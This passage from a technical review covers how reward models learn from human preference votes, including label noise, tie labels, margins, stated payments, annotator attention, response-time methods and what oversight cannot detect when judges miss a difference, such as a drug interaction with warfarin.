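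When Wu reversed labels at random, DeBERTa's margin halved once 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's once 33% were. Accuracy hardly changed. With 30% of labels reversed, DeBERTa scored the chosen answer above the rejected one only 4.5 percentage points less often than with the original labels. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the margin shrinks so much more than accuracy. If 90% of annotators prefer an answer and 30% of their labels are reversed, that answer still gets 66% of the labels. The best-fitting score difference falls from 2.2 to 0.66 but stays positive, and accuracy depends only on its sign.

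The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With 50% reversed, the labels were pure noise, yet the rank correlation with length was 0.39. Random labels contain no preference for length, so this correlation must have come from the model's starting weights or the training process. A reward model with no useful signal can therefore still favor longer answers, although the scores in this case were nearly equal.

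Wu then used the damaged models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a model trained on the original labels scored the chosen answers. By those scores, selection with the original model gained 0.335 points, and selection with the 50% model gained essentially nothing. Yet every damaged model's own scores rose as it had more answers to choose from. This test can't reveal a bias already present in the original labels, because the scoring model would share it.

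Wu reversed either the 30% of labels with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. The next table shows how often the preferences of DeBERTa trained on the altered labels differed on test pairs from those of the model trained on the original labels.

| Training labels reversed | Test preferences that changed |
|---|---|
| Random 10% | 11% |
| Random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the largest margins | 23% |
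| The 30% with the smallest margins | 40% |
| Random 50% | 44% |

Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most of what a reward model learns, which fits the larger training updates they produce.

### Are errors on close pairs cheap?

Wu reversed the labels, whereas a discrimination threshold would only randomise them. Wu's result therefore conflicts less than it seems to with Brocai and Becker's argument that an AI judge's inconsistent verdict on a close pair is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose that annotators pick the better answer in 60% of close pairs. If they could not see the difference, the figure would fall to 50%. Reversing their labels would lower it to 40%, twice the drop. Randomising the labels on the closest 30% of pairs is the same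 as reversing a random half of them, or 15% of the dataset.

Wu's close pairs may not have been near-ties for the annotators. If the original labels had been pure guesses, reversing them would have made no difference on average. The damage implies that the labels followed some pattern, which the model then learned backwards. The pattern could have been a real difference in quality that annotators noticed, or a shared habit such as choosing the longer answer. Wu doesn't explain how the margins were calculated, so it is hard to tell which pairs these were.

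The table also hints that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Reversing a random 30% of labels changed fewer preferences than reversing either selected 30%, even the set of clearest pairs. A model can learn a systematic reversal as a rule, whereas random reversals partly cancel out.

Errors on close pairs therefore do little harm when they are independent, and can do much more when they share a cause. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers loses at most δ on that pair, but a reward model applies whatever it learned there to answers that aren't close. A simple variation on Wu's experiment, replacing the labels on close pairs with coin flips, would settle how much harm a threshold does.

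### Recording ties

The obvious remedy is to let annotators report ties and give ties their own loss. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 with the Rao–Kupper model. Training on a tie label then moves the two scores closer together, with a strength equal to the difference between the model's probabilities of a win and a loss, which is zero when the scores are equal.

They also calculated what happens to a developer who forces annotators to choose when the Rao–Kupper model is true and they settle ties by coin flip. For a true score difference D, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives

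D + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−D) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−D) ]

The added term always pulls the estimate towards zero. When θ is 2, equal answers tie a third of the time, and a true difference of 0.2 is estimated as 0.18. When θ is 5, equal answers tie two thirds of the time, and the same difference is estimated as 0.11.

For datasets without ties, Liu and colleagues used the formula to correct the score differences during training. With θ set to 5, the accuracy of a very small language model on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. But accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, and the correction never changes that, so the gain probably came from a side effect on training rather than from better estimates of strength. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons they decided.

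Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels for these experiments, so they asked two AI models which pairs in HH-RLHF were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other 3,553, both far smaller shares than Arena users declare. Training with ties helped more as the share of tied pairs in the training data grew, and it helped most when every pair was tied. In that case, the ordinary method learned only from choices between answers that an AI judge had called equal.

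Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, proposed a simpler method. They kept the Bradley–Terry model and replaced the label with a number z between 0 and 1:

loss = −z · log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) · log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. A win for the first answer is labelled 1, a loss 0 and a tie 0.5. On average, a label of 0.5 has the same effect on the scores as a label chosen by a fair coin flip, but without the noise. It also prevents a bias toward longer answers, provided that annotators who would otherwise have chosen the longer answer press the tie button. It doesn't remove the shrinkage that the formula above describes.

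The method assumes that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. To make this more likely, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Psychologists use the same percentage to define a just noticeable difference, but they apply it to one person's repeated judgments rather than to a population.

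In the tests, a large reward model assigned each pair a probability, which was converted into labels of varying detail. The next table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on a separate benchmark.

| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

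Most of the improvement came from adding the tie. However, the simulated labels were built to satisfy the averaging assumption, and human labels may not satisfy it. In another test, with the number of training pairs fixed, making a quarter of them ties raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9%, but larger shares lowered it below 83.2%. Llama's accuracy showed no clear trend. When every pair was a tie, the two models' accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, because a model that gives every answer the same score fits such data perfectly.

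Some developers drop close pairs. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four grades of preference for Llama 3, merged the top two and discarded the rest. This removes the labels most likely to reflect a tie-breaking habit, along with any weak evidence in those guesses. None of the remaining labels marks two answers as about equally good, so the model's scores for near-ties depend on what it learned from clear pairs.

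### Margins

Meta had used its grades differently for Llama 2 in 2023, by requiring a larger score difference where annotators reported a stronger preference. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, brought the idea to direct preference optimisation. They set m to an increasing function of the difference between two known quality scores. In tests on making film reviews positive and text less toxic, they looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and closeness to the original language model. Between 57% and 100% of these, depending on the test, came from training with margins.

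Margins give more weight to clear preferences, but near-ties still affect the model. If m is zero, the formula is the ordinary loss, and an annotator's guess still pushes equal scores apart with a strength of 0.50. Multiplying the loss by m, as some later methods do, gives such a label no weight. The next table compares the options for a near-tie whose responses the model scores equally, and for one whose scores it has wrongly separated by a point, perhaps because one response is longer.

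| Treatment of the near-tie | Push at a difference of 0 | Push at a difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, with or without a margin of 0 | 0.50 apart | 0.27 apart or 0.73 together, depending on the label |
| Target of 0.5 | none | 0.23 together |
| Rao–Kupper tie with θ at 2 | none | 0.42 together |
| Weight of 0, or pair dropped | none | none |

Only the two methods that record a tie reliably pull the scores back together.

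Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, aimed at the same problem with a margin based on disagreement. They asked an AI model for ten judgments on each training pair. If k of the ten favour the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − 5| / 5

so it is 1 when the judgments are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. Their example is a question about the capital of France with the answers "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris". An ordinary reward model gave the first a 71% chance of winning, and the regularised model gave it 53%. On 26 test pairs that people had classed as indistinguishable, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of the split rose only from 0.63 to 0.65. That is too small a change on too few pairs to show that the method works for near-ties. Ten samples from one AI model may also agree because of a bias they share.

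Later work looked for margins that don't depend on numerical ratings. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, proposed showing annotators two preferences and asking which is stronger. If A's lead over B is judged larger than C's lead over D, the model's current score difference between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

loss = −log σ(Δ_AB − Δ_CD)

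The second difference is held fixed during training, since the model could otherwise reduce the loss by reversing its ranking of C and D. The margin is also limited to a set range to keep training stable.

In the main simulation, AI-generated quality scores determined which preference was stronger. The results depended on how often weak preferences appeared in the comparisons. When every preference was the stronger of the two equally often, the new method's test accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the best existing method, even when the existing methods included one that used the true margins. The gain came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell. When Chittepu and colleagues paired preferences at random, strong preferences were more often the stronger of the two, accuracy was lower, and the score differences tracked the true margins better. They recommend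 random pairing for developers who care most about the quality of the finished model's answers, so reward model training can evidently put too much emphasis on close pairs.

### When "equal" has to be transitive

Some methods derive new labels from existing judgments. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built ranked lists of robot movements. An annotator compares each new movement with one member of a group already in the list. If the annotator calls them equal, the new movement joins the group. If not, a binary search continues above or below the group. Every pair in the finished list then becomes a training label, with members of the same group labelled as equal.

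The method explicitly assumes that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. This assumption can produce wrong rankings. For example, outputs A to E might have values rising from 0 to 2.4, with a discrimination threshold of 1. If they arrive in that order and the annotator compares each with the one before, all five join one group, and the list labels all ten pairs as equal. A new output, C*, then arrives with a value of 1.25. If the annotator compares C* with A, C* wins and goes above the whole group. The training data now rank C* above E, although E is better by 1.15 and any direct comparison would show it.

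Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in practice, but report that their method still worked well with noisy labels and real annotators. The damage should be small when most items are far apart. A developer can avoid it by deriving new labels only from chains of wins, because wins remain transitive under a fixed threshold.

Tie labels can be used even when ties aren't transitive. If a developer collects all ten verdicts on A to E, records each tie as 0.5 and fits the Bradley–Terry model, the scores come out at about −2.0, −1.3, 0, 1.3 and 2.0. The spacing is uneven, but the order is correct because the six wins separate the outputs. Each tie counts as evidence about two outputs and doesn't force their scores to be equal.

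### A benchmark for equal answers

The "Ties" section of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models treat equally good answers. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The section's score combines two conditions. The model must rate every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

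Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 2.0, "green" at 1.1 and "brown" at 0.5. It meets the first condition but fails the second, since green is 0.6 above brown but 0.9 below red. Reinforcement learning with this model would reward a switch from green to red more than a switch from brown to green. The trained language model might then always answer "red", which is no more correct and makes its answers less varied.

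In 2025, the reward model with the highest overall score on the benchmark scored 81.2 on Ties, and the best Ties score among the leading models was 90.6. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 and 56.0 when trained on each of two preference datasets alone, but 87.6 when trained on both. AI judges that give marks out of ten may meet the second condition more easily, because Malik and colleagues found that such judges often give several answers the same mark.

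Scores on most other sections were more closely related than Ties scores to how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers on standard tasks. Malik and colleagues suggest that those tasks don't require the skill that Ties measures, which is plausible, since choosing one correct answer over another doesn't lower the score on them. Ties also uses answers that are equally correct by design, so it can show that a model exaggerates differences that don't matter, but not whether the model can rank answers correctly when small differences matter.

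### What wins and losses leave out

Even if a judge could detect every difference in quality, however small, comparisons alone would not give a developer all the information needed. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always find the best available model.

The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while another cares more about poetry and prefers model 2. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical datasets. A training method given identical data must choose the same model for both developers, so it will choose the wrong model for one of them.

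The Bradley–Terry model seems to solve this problem, since it turns the share of votes into a distance between two answers. Whitfill and Slocum object that people will choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one nearly every time, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice just as often. The vote shares are the same even though the choice of medical advice matters more.

They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgments, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, and some annotators stated values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. If w is the stated amount and Δ the difference between the preferred answer's score and the other's, the training loss is

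loss = (Δ − w)²

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could say which model was better overall. Training on payments favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary direct preference optimisation. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on payments succeeded 91.7% of the time and direct preference optimisation 33.3%. These rates add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as a success when the annotator had no preference between the models, which must have happened in about a quarter of the 48 cases.

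In a full training run on the human data, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time with payments and 51.1% without. Weighting each pair by its stated value widened the gap, to 56.7% with payments and 52.8% without. Training on payments did better when the answers differed in substance and worse when they differed in style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on payments won 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other model. The first experiment is stronger evidence, because accuracy in the full run ranged from 34% to 65% when a single training setting was changed, a much larger effect than the choice of method had in the main comparison.

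Chittepu and colleagues propose asking which of two preferences is stronger, which the theorem doesn't rule out. This can relate preferences on different prompts, and in the two-prompt case it would show which model each developer prefers. With more prompts, the developer may need to know whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones, and a few comparisons of strength won't always settle that.

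### Do strength labels escape the threshold?

A person who can't tell which of two answers is better also can't say how much better it is. Shown the two sleep answers, an annotator might name zero, or guess a winner and offer a few cents. Strength labels therefore add information mainly about differences that annotators can already see. For near-ties, they limit how much a guess can distort the scores. With the squared loss, a payment of zero pulls the two scores together, and a guess backed by a few cents separates them only slightly.

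Judgments of strength also have thresholds. An annotator may be sure that one improvement is worth more than another when the values are $1 and $10, but not when they are $5.00 and $5.50. Annotators in Whitfill and Slocum's study agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set. If this figure measures agreement on the winner, the earlier formula gives an accuracy of about 79% and a typical gap of 1.2 thresholds, so the data probably contain many near-ties too.

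Averaging many payments, like pooling many votes, may reveal a small difference but can't correct an error that the annotators share. An annotator who overlooks a dangerous dose in the sixth paragraph will offer little or nothing for the safer answer. That low payment trains the reward model to treat the difference as minor, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a guess with the same weight as any other label.

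## Can a near-even split of votes hide a large difference?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two poems and split 50–50. The poems are equally good, so another 10,000 annotators would split the same way. The same annotators then compare two answers to a patient who has a headache and takes the blood thinner warfarin. Both answers are fluent and reassuring, but one recommends paracetamol and the other ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin. Hardly any annotators know this and nobody looks it up, so they split 50–50 again.

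The poems are close in value, but the medical answers differ by a large amount that the votes don't show. A Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a score difference of zero. Nothing in these votes would train a reward model to score paracetamol above ibuprofen.

People also miss errors they know enough to catch. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the first experiment on this illusion, by Erickson and Mattson. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted, but participants still gave answers like "two" 52.3% of the time.

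### Attention as a multiplier

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes both kinds of pair with one formula. The log-odds of a vote are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two choices. In Xing's model,

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the true gap between the answers, whereas in the previous section it was the difference between a reward model's scores. The multiplier β is the attention the judge gives this pair. The default η covers anything that shifts votes regardless of the gap, such as the order of the answers or a preference for a certain format. The formula is motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. The more effort the information takes, the lower β is.

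If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model with all the scores multiplied by β, and the ranking is unaffected. Problems arise when attention varies between pairs. With no default, a judge is right 75% of the time when βΔ is 1.10, so the threshold δ is 1.10/β, and a pair that gets a tenth of the attention has ten times the threshold.

Votes reveal only the total, η + βΔ. A 55–45 split means the total is 0.2, which could come from very different values of η and βΔ.

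| Explanation for a 55% vote | Default η | Attention β | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner is slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The winner is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 |
| The answers are equal and the winner has a nicer format | 0.2 | any | 0 |
| The winner is much worse, but has a nicer format | 0.4 | 0.05 | −4 |

With full attention (β = 1), the winner in the second row would get 98% of the votes, and the one in the last row would get 3%. But the 55% result doesn't show which row is true. Xing proves that for any values a developer might assign to the outputs, and any levels of attention, there are defaults that reproduce the votes exactly. Even if the developer knows there are no defaults, any values that put each pair's majority winner ahead will fit. Collecting more votes or training a larger reward model can't show which explanation is true, because they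 all predict the same votes.

### Every majority right, but the wrong winner

Varying attention can also put outputs in the wrong order. Suppose a doctor would value three answers to the warfarin question at 2, 1 and 0. Answer A recommends paracetamol, with a safe dose and advice on when to see a doctor. Answer B recommends paracetamol without a dose, but warns against ibuprofen. Answer C recommends ibuprofen. Annotators who see B next to C learn from B's warning that C is dangerous, but those who see A next to C get no such warning.

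| Pair | Gap | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |

The better answer wins most of the votes in every pair. Yet if each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first and predicts that B would beat A 53% of the time, although A won 60% of the votes between them.

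This happens because the Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their total wins when every pair has equally many votes. B won 64% of its votes and A only 60%. Most of B's wins came against C, whose error B had exposed, while A got little credit for being even further ahead of C. The values and the ratios between the log-odds come from Xing's example, which doesn't include a story.

More votes in the same proportions would only make the wrong order look more certain. But the order depends on how often the developer samples each pair. A would come first if the pair A and B received one and a half times as many votes as each of the other pairs.

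A developer with many votes on each pair can detect this problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's log-odds against C should equal A's against B plus B's against C. Here the sum is 2.4, but the actual figure is 0.4. A typical preference dataset has only one vote per pair, which is too few to estimate the pair's log-odds. The check also misses some distortions. The log-odds still add up if attention is equally low for every pair, or if annotators favour concise answers by a fixed amount. In the second case, the fitted scores include a bonus for concision.

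### The cost of low attention

Suppose that there is no default and that a developer wants to know which of two answers is better, with at most a probability α of getting it wrong. Xing proves that the number of votes n must satisfy

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (βΔ)²

For an error rate of 5%, the numerator is 3.24. The next table uses a gap of 1, which is slightly less than the threshold of a fully attentive judge. No method can succeed with fewer votes than the third column shows. The last column shows approximately how many votes a simple majority vote needs.

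| Attention β | Votes for the better answer | Minimum votes | Votes for a reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 324 | 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 32,400 | 108,000 |
| 0 | 50% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

If annotators' attention falls to a tenth, the developer needs about 100 times as many votes. Paying annotators ten times as much per vote would therefore be worthwhile if it raised their attention from 0.1 to 1.

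Defaults also do more harm when attention is low. Suppose the worse answer has a nicer format, which shifts the log-odds by 0.2 in its favour. At full attention, the better answer still gets 69% of the votes. At one-tenth attention, it gets 47.5%, so a large vote will almost certainly favour the worse answer.

Some developers save money by asking annotators only about pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. This makes sense under the Bradley–Terry model, where a vote is most informative about the gap when the odds are even. In Xing's model, the information in each vote is also proportional to β². If the odds are even because nobody notices the difference, the votes are close to coin flips and the developer learns almost nothing from them.

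### Looking for uneven attention in Arena votes

Xing checked whether log-odds add up in 57,477 public votes from Chatbot Arena. After Xing dropped ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Xing then split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic remainder that no set of scores could.

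The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total (measured in squared log-odds). Some of that is chance, because a finite sample of votes would not fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly even if the model were exactly true. In 2,000 simulated datasets where it was true, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The votes therefore don't fit a single set of Bradley–Terry scores, but the misfit is small. It is 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. No individual loop of three models stood out. The test shows that noise alone doesn't explain the misfit, but it doesn't show that any two models are in the wrong order.

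The result also does not show that attention is the cause. Xing points out that the votes pool many prompts and users, and pooling people with different tastes can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention. The result also covers only the pairs that the site chose to show. Finally, it depends on how the analyst treats ties. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the excess weakened (p = 0.06), and it was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing attributes this to ties carrying little information and diluting the signal. That may be right, but a hidden difference is a likely reason for users to declare a tie, so dropping ties may also leave out many of the pairs where attention was lowest.

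### How long a decision takes

Votes alone can't show whether a near-even split comes from inattentive voters or from a small difference between the options, so developers need a second measurement. Response time is the obvious candidate, since websites can record it easily. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the options are close.

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology. The judge starts out undecided and accumulates evidence, which fluctuates at random but drifts on average towards the better answer at a speed v. When the running total reaches a barrier at +a, the judge picks A. If it reaches −a first, the judge picks B. A cautious judge has a higher barrier, and so takes longer but makes fewer mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the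 resulting formulas:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) · [P(A) − P(B)]

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with 2av as the score difference, so votes alone give only the product of the barrier a and the drift v. Adding the mean time makes it possible to estimate each separately. When v is zero, the mean time is a². The time that a website records also includes reading the answers and clicking.

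| Pair and judge | Drift v | Barrier a | Votes for the better answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Near-tie | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Even closer near-tie, more cautious judge | 0.05 | 2 | 55% | 3.99 |

The last two rows have identical votes, but the cautious judge takes four times as long.

Xing looked for this pattern in an existing experiment with known gaps. In 31,854 trials, 25 people saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The gap, meaning how much closer one bar was than the other, ranged from zero to three steps in either direction. Responses averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. A single response time carried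 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more than the choice but still very little compared with the up to two bits that knowing the size exactly would provide.

Participants in the experiment also differed widely in sensitivity. The multiplier β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the least sensitive person needed a gap six times as large as the most sensitive one did to be right equally often. Participants also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step in the gap. This tendency may be a default like η, or people may look longer at a bar they have already begun to favour.

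### Training on response times

Several recent methods use response times to train reward models. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, start from a consequence of the formulas above. If Y is +1 for a vote for A and −1 for a vote for B, and the barrier is 1, the gap equals the mean of Y divided by the mean decision time. A reward model could learn the gap r by minimising (Y − r·t)², where t is a prediction of the mean time for that pair. However, any error in t would then distort r. They therefore add a correction:

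loss = [Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t]²

T is the observed time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the gap, which can be made from the votes alone. If r₀ is correct, an error in t does not change the average result. If both are slightly off, the distortion depends on products of small errors, which are much smaller than the errors themselves. In synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one with image preferences, this loss beat both the simpler version and training on votes alone.

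Response times help mainly when preferences are clear. When the drift increases from 2 to 3, the share of votes for the better answer rises only from 98% to 99.8%, but the mean response time falls by almost a third. Li and colleagues likewise found that response times improved estimates of strong preferences and added little for weak ones. The method therefore gives developers the least extra information about near-ties, where they need it most.

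*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose 60 annotators mildly prefer A, with a drift of 1 towards it, and 40 strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2. With a barrier of 1, A gets about 54% of the votes, even though the average drift favours B. B's supporters answer faster, and the method uses this to recover the average. It works even if each person votes only once, provided everyone has the same barrier. On 13,793 choices between money now and more money later, its estimates were slightly closer to the participants' average preferences than a Bradley–Terry model's (a cosine similarity of 0.998 against about 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match).

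People read at different speeds, and some are more cautious than others. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, deal with this by using only the order of response times, and only within one annotator's work. Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. Let s₁ and s₂ be the reward model's score differences between the chosen and rejected answers in the two pairs. Training maximises

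e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) · e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

This rewards the model for making s₁, the difference for the faster choice, larger than s₂. The 1 represents an imaginary pair with a difference of zero, which always ranks last, so training also pushes both differences above zero. With a single choice, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In simulations, ResponseRank matched that model's performance with 61–83% of the data.

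Real response times were not a useful signal when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. They suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the signal. Reading time is another likely problem. The bars produced a difference of 0.8 seconds in response time, but raters in Broukhim and colleagues' study spent 79 seconds on a typical pair of texts, and a slightly longer answer could easily add more than 0.8 seconds.

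Ranking pairs by the level of agreement among four annotators worked better, raising the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. But agreement is measured from the votes, and the annotators split evenly on the warfarin answers, so this method would treat the choice between them as a weak preference, just as the Bradley–Terry model does.

Even a perfectly recorded decision time measures how easily someone sees a difference, not how much it matters. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of a misspelling and dangerous medical advice, a reader can spot the misspelling almost at once, while the medical error takes some thought. A method that treats faster decisions as stronger preferences would give more weight to the misspelling.

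### Can a slow answer reveal an error that nobody noticed?

In the drift-diffusion model, a near-even split can hide a large difference. Suppose the gap between two medical answers is 2, but the judge picks up only a twentieth of the evidence. The drift is then 0.1, the same as when the gap is 0.1 and the judge picks up everything. If the barrier, which represents the judge's caution, is also the same, both pairs get a 55% vote and a mean decision time of 1.00. Response times help separate the judge's caution from the drift, but they don't separate the size of the gap from how much of it the judge notices.

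The model could be wrong about this, because a reader might slow down at an odd sentence without knowing why. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) tested this with grammatical errors. They tracked the eyes of 77 students reading sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication." After each sentence disappeared, the students said whether anything was wrong with it.

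They noticed only 21.7% of the errors. When they noticed one, they spent about 746 milliseconds longer on the sentence than when they missed it. When they missed it, their total reading time was practically the same as for a correct sentence. Their eyes stayed on the verb about 20 milliseconds longer, but Staub and colleagues attribute this to "are" being less predictable there, not to the error. The same experiment with factual errors would be more relevant, because a grammatical slip is very different from a dangerous drug recommendation. But a reader who doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin has even less reason to slow down.

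Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, secretly swapped people's choices of pictures in two experiments with a total of 64 participants. Participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it. Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants usually noticed the swaps but hesitated to say so. If so, the pupil response isn't evidence of differences that people missed. The evidence on unreported swaps is also thin, since only 11 people in the first experiment had data for that condition. In Wu's experiment with chatbot answers, participants' justifications after unreported swaps were indistinguishable from their other justifications in length and timing, so a website's records of response times alone would have shown nothing unusual.

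A quick answer can be misleading too. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) analyses people who don't know how large the gap is, and shows that their early decisions can be better than their late ones. The longer they search without finding a clear difference, the more reason they have to think the options are close and further thought isn't worthwhile. When the difference is hidden, this sensible rule leads an annotator to stop before finding the error. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), a study of chess moves, adds that people should decide sooner when they lose more by thinking longer. An annotator paid per comparison may therefore choose between the warfarin answers within seconds, and a method like ResponseRank would record a strong preference.

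A more direct way to find hidden differences is to change how much attention people pay. A developer could assign annotators at random to two groups, and ask one to vote as usual and the other to check every medical claim first. If the groups' attention levels are β₁ and β₂ and the default is the same in both, the log-odds differ by

(β₂ − β₁)Δ

The default cancels out, so the direction of the change shows which answer is better. In two cases from the first table, the winner got 55% of the votes with an attention of 0.05, once with a gap of 4 and once with a gap of −4. If checking raises attention to 0.5, the winner's share rises to 88% in the first case, where it is much better, and drops to 17% in the second, where it is much worse. The two poems would stay at 50–50. About 25 votes in each group are enough to detect a change from 55% to 88%, whereas confirming a 55% majority in an ordinary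 vote takes about 785.

Fairly small changes can make readers more attentive. Erickson and Mattson moved Moses to the start of the sentence and asked whether it was true or false, and wrong answers fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. Staub and colleagues included some sentences with obvious agreement errors in a second experiment, and students then noticed 35.5% of the subtle errors. When they showed 28 of the original students one of the faulty sentences and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 found the error.

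If the split doesn't change, however, the developer can't conclude that the answers are equally good. Annotators who have no information about drug interactions may still divide evenly after carefully rereading both warfarin answers.

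## What can human oversight guarantee about differences no judge can detect?

Suppose the annotators reread both warfarin answers and still split 50–50. A developer who has only their votes can't tell whether paracetamol is the better advice, ibuprofen is, or the two are equal. Each possibility is a different value function, or assignment of latent values to answers, but all three predict the same votes.

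### Two worlds with the same votes

Suppose paracetamol is better than ibuprofen by an amount G in world 1, ibuprofen is better by G in world 2, and no judge can detect the difference. A training method then gets the same votes in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it ends up recommending paracetamol with probability p, it loses (1 − p)G on average in world 1 and pG in world 2. These losses add up to G, so at least one of them is G/2 or more. No method can therefore guarantee an average loss below G/2, which is what a coin toss loses in either world. Extra votes don't help, because they are also the same in both worlds.

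The argument also works for policies, which are rules that give an answer to every prompt. A policy's loss in each world is how far it falls short of the best policy for that world. Let G be the smallest total loss across the two worlds that any single policy can achieve. Any training method then produces a policy with a loss of at least G/2 in at least one of the worlds. G is large when no policy does well in both worlds, and small when one does. For example, telling the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking either drug might be nearly the best answer in both worlds, and then the developer loses little by not knowing which world is real.

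For a near-tie, G is at most δ. For a hidden difference such as the drug interaction, it has no such limit.

### When the votes differ slightly

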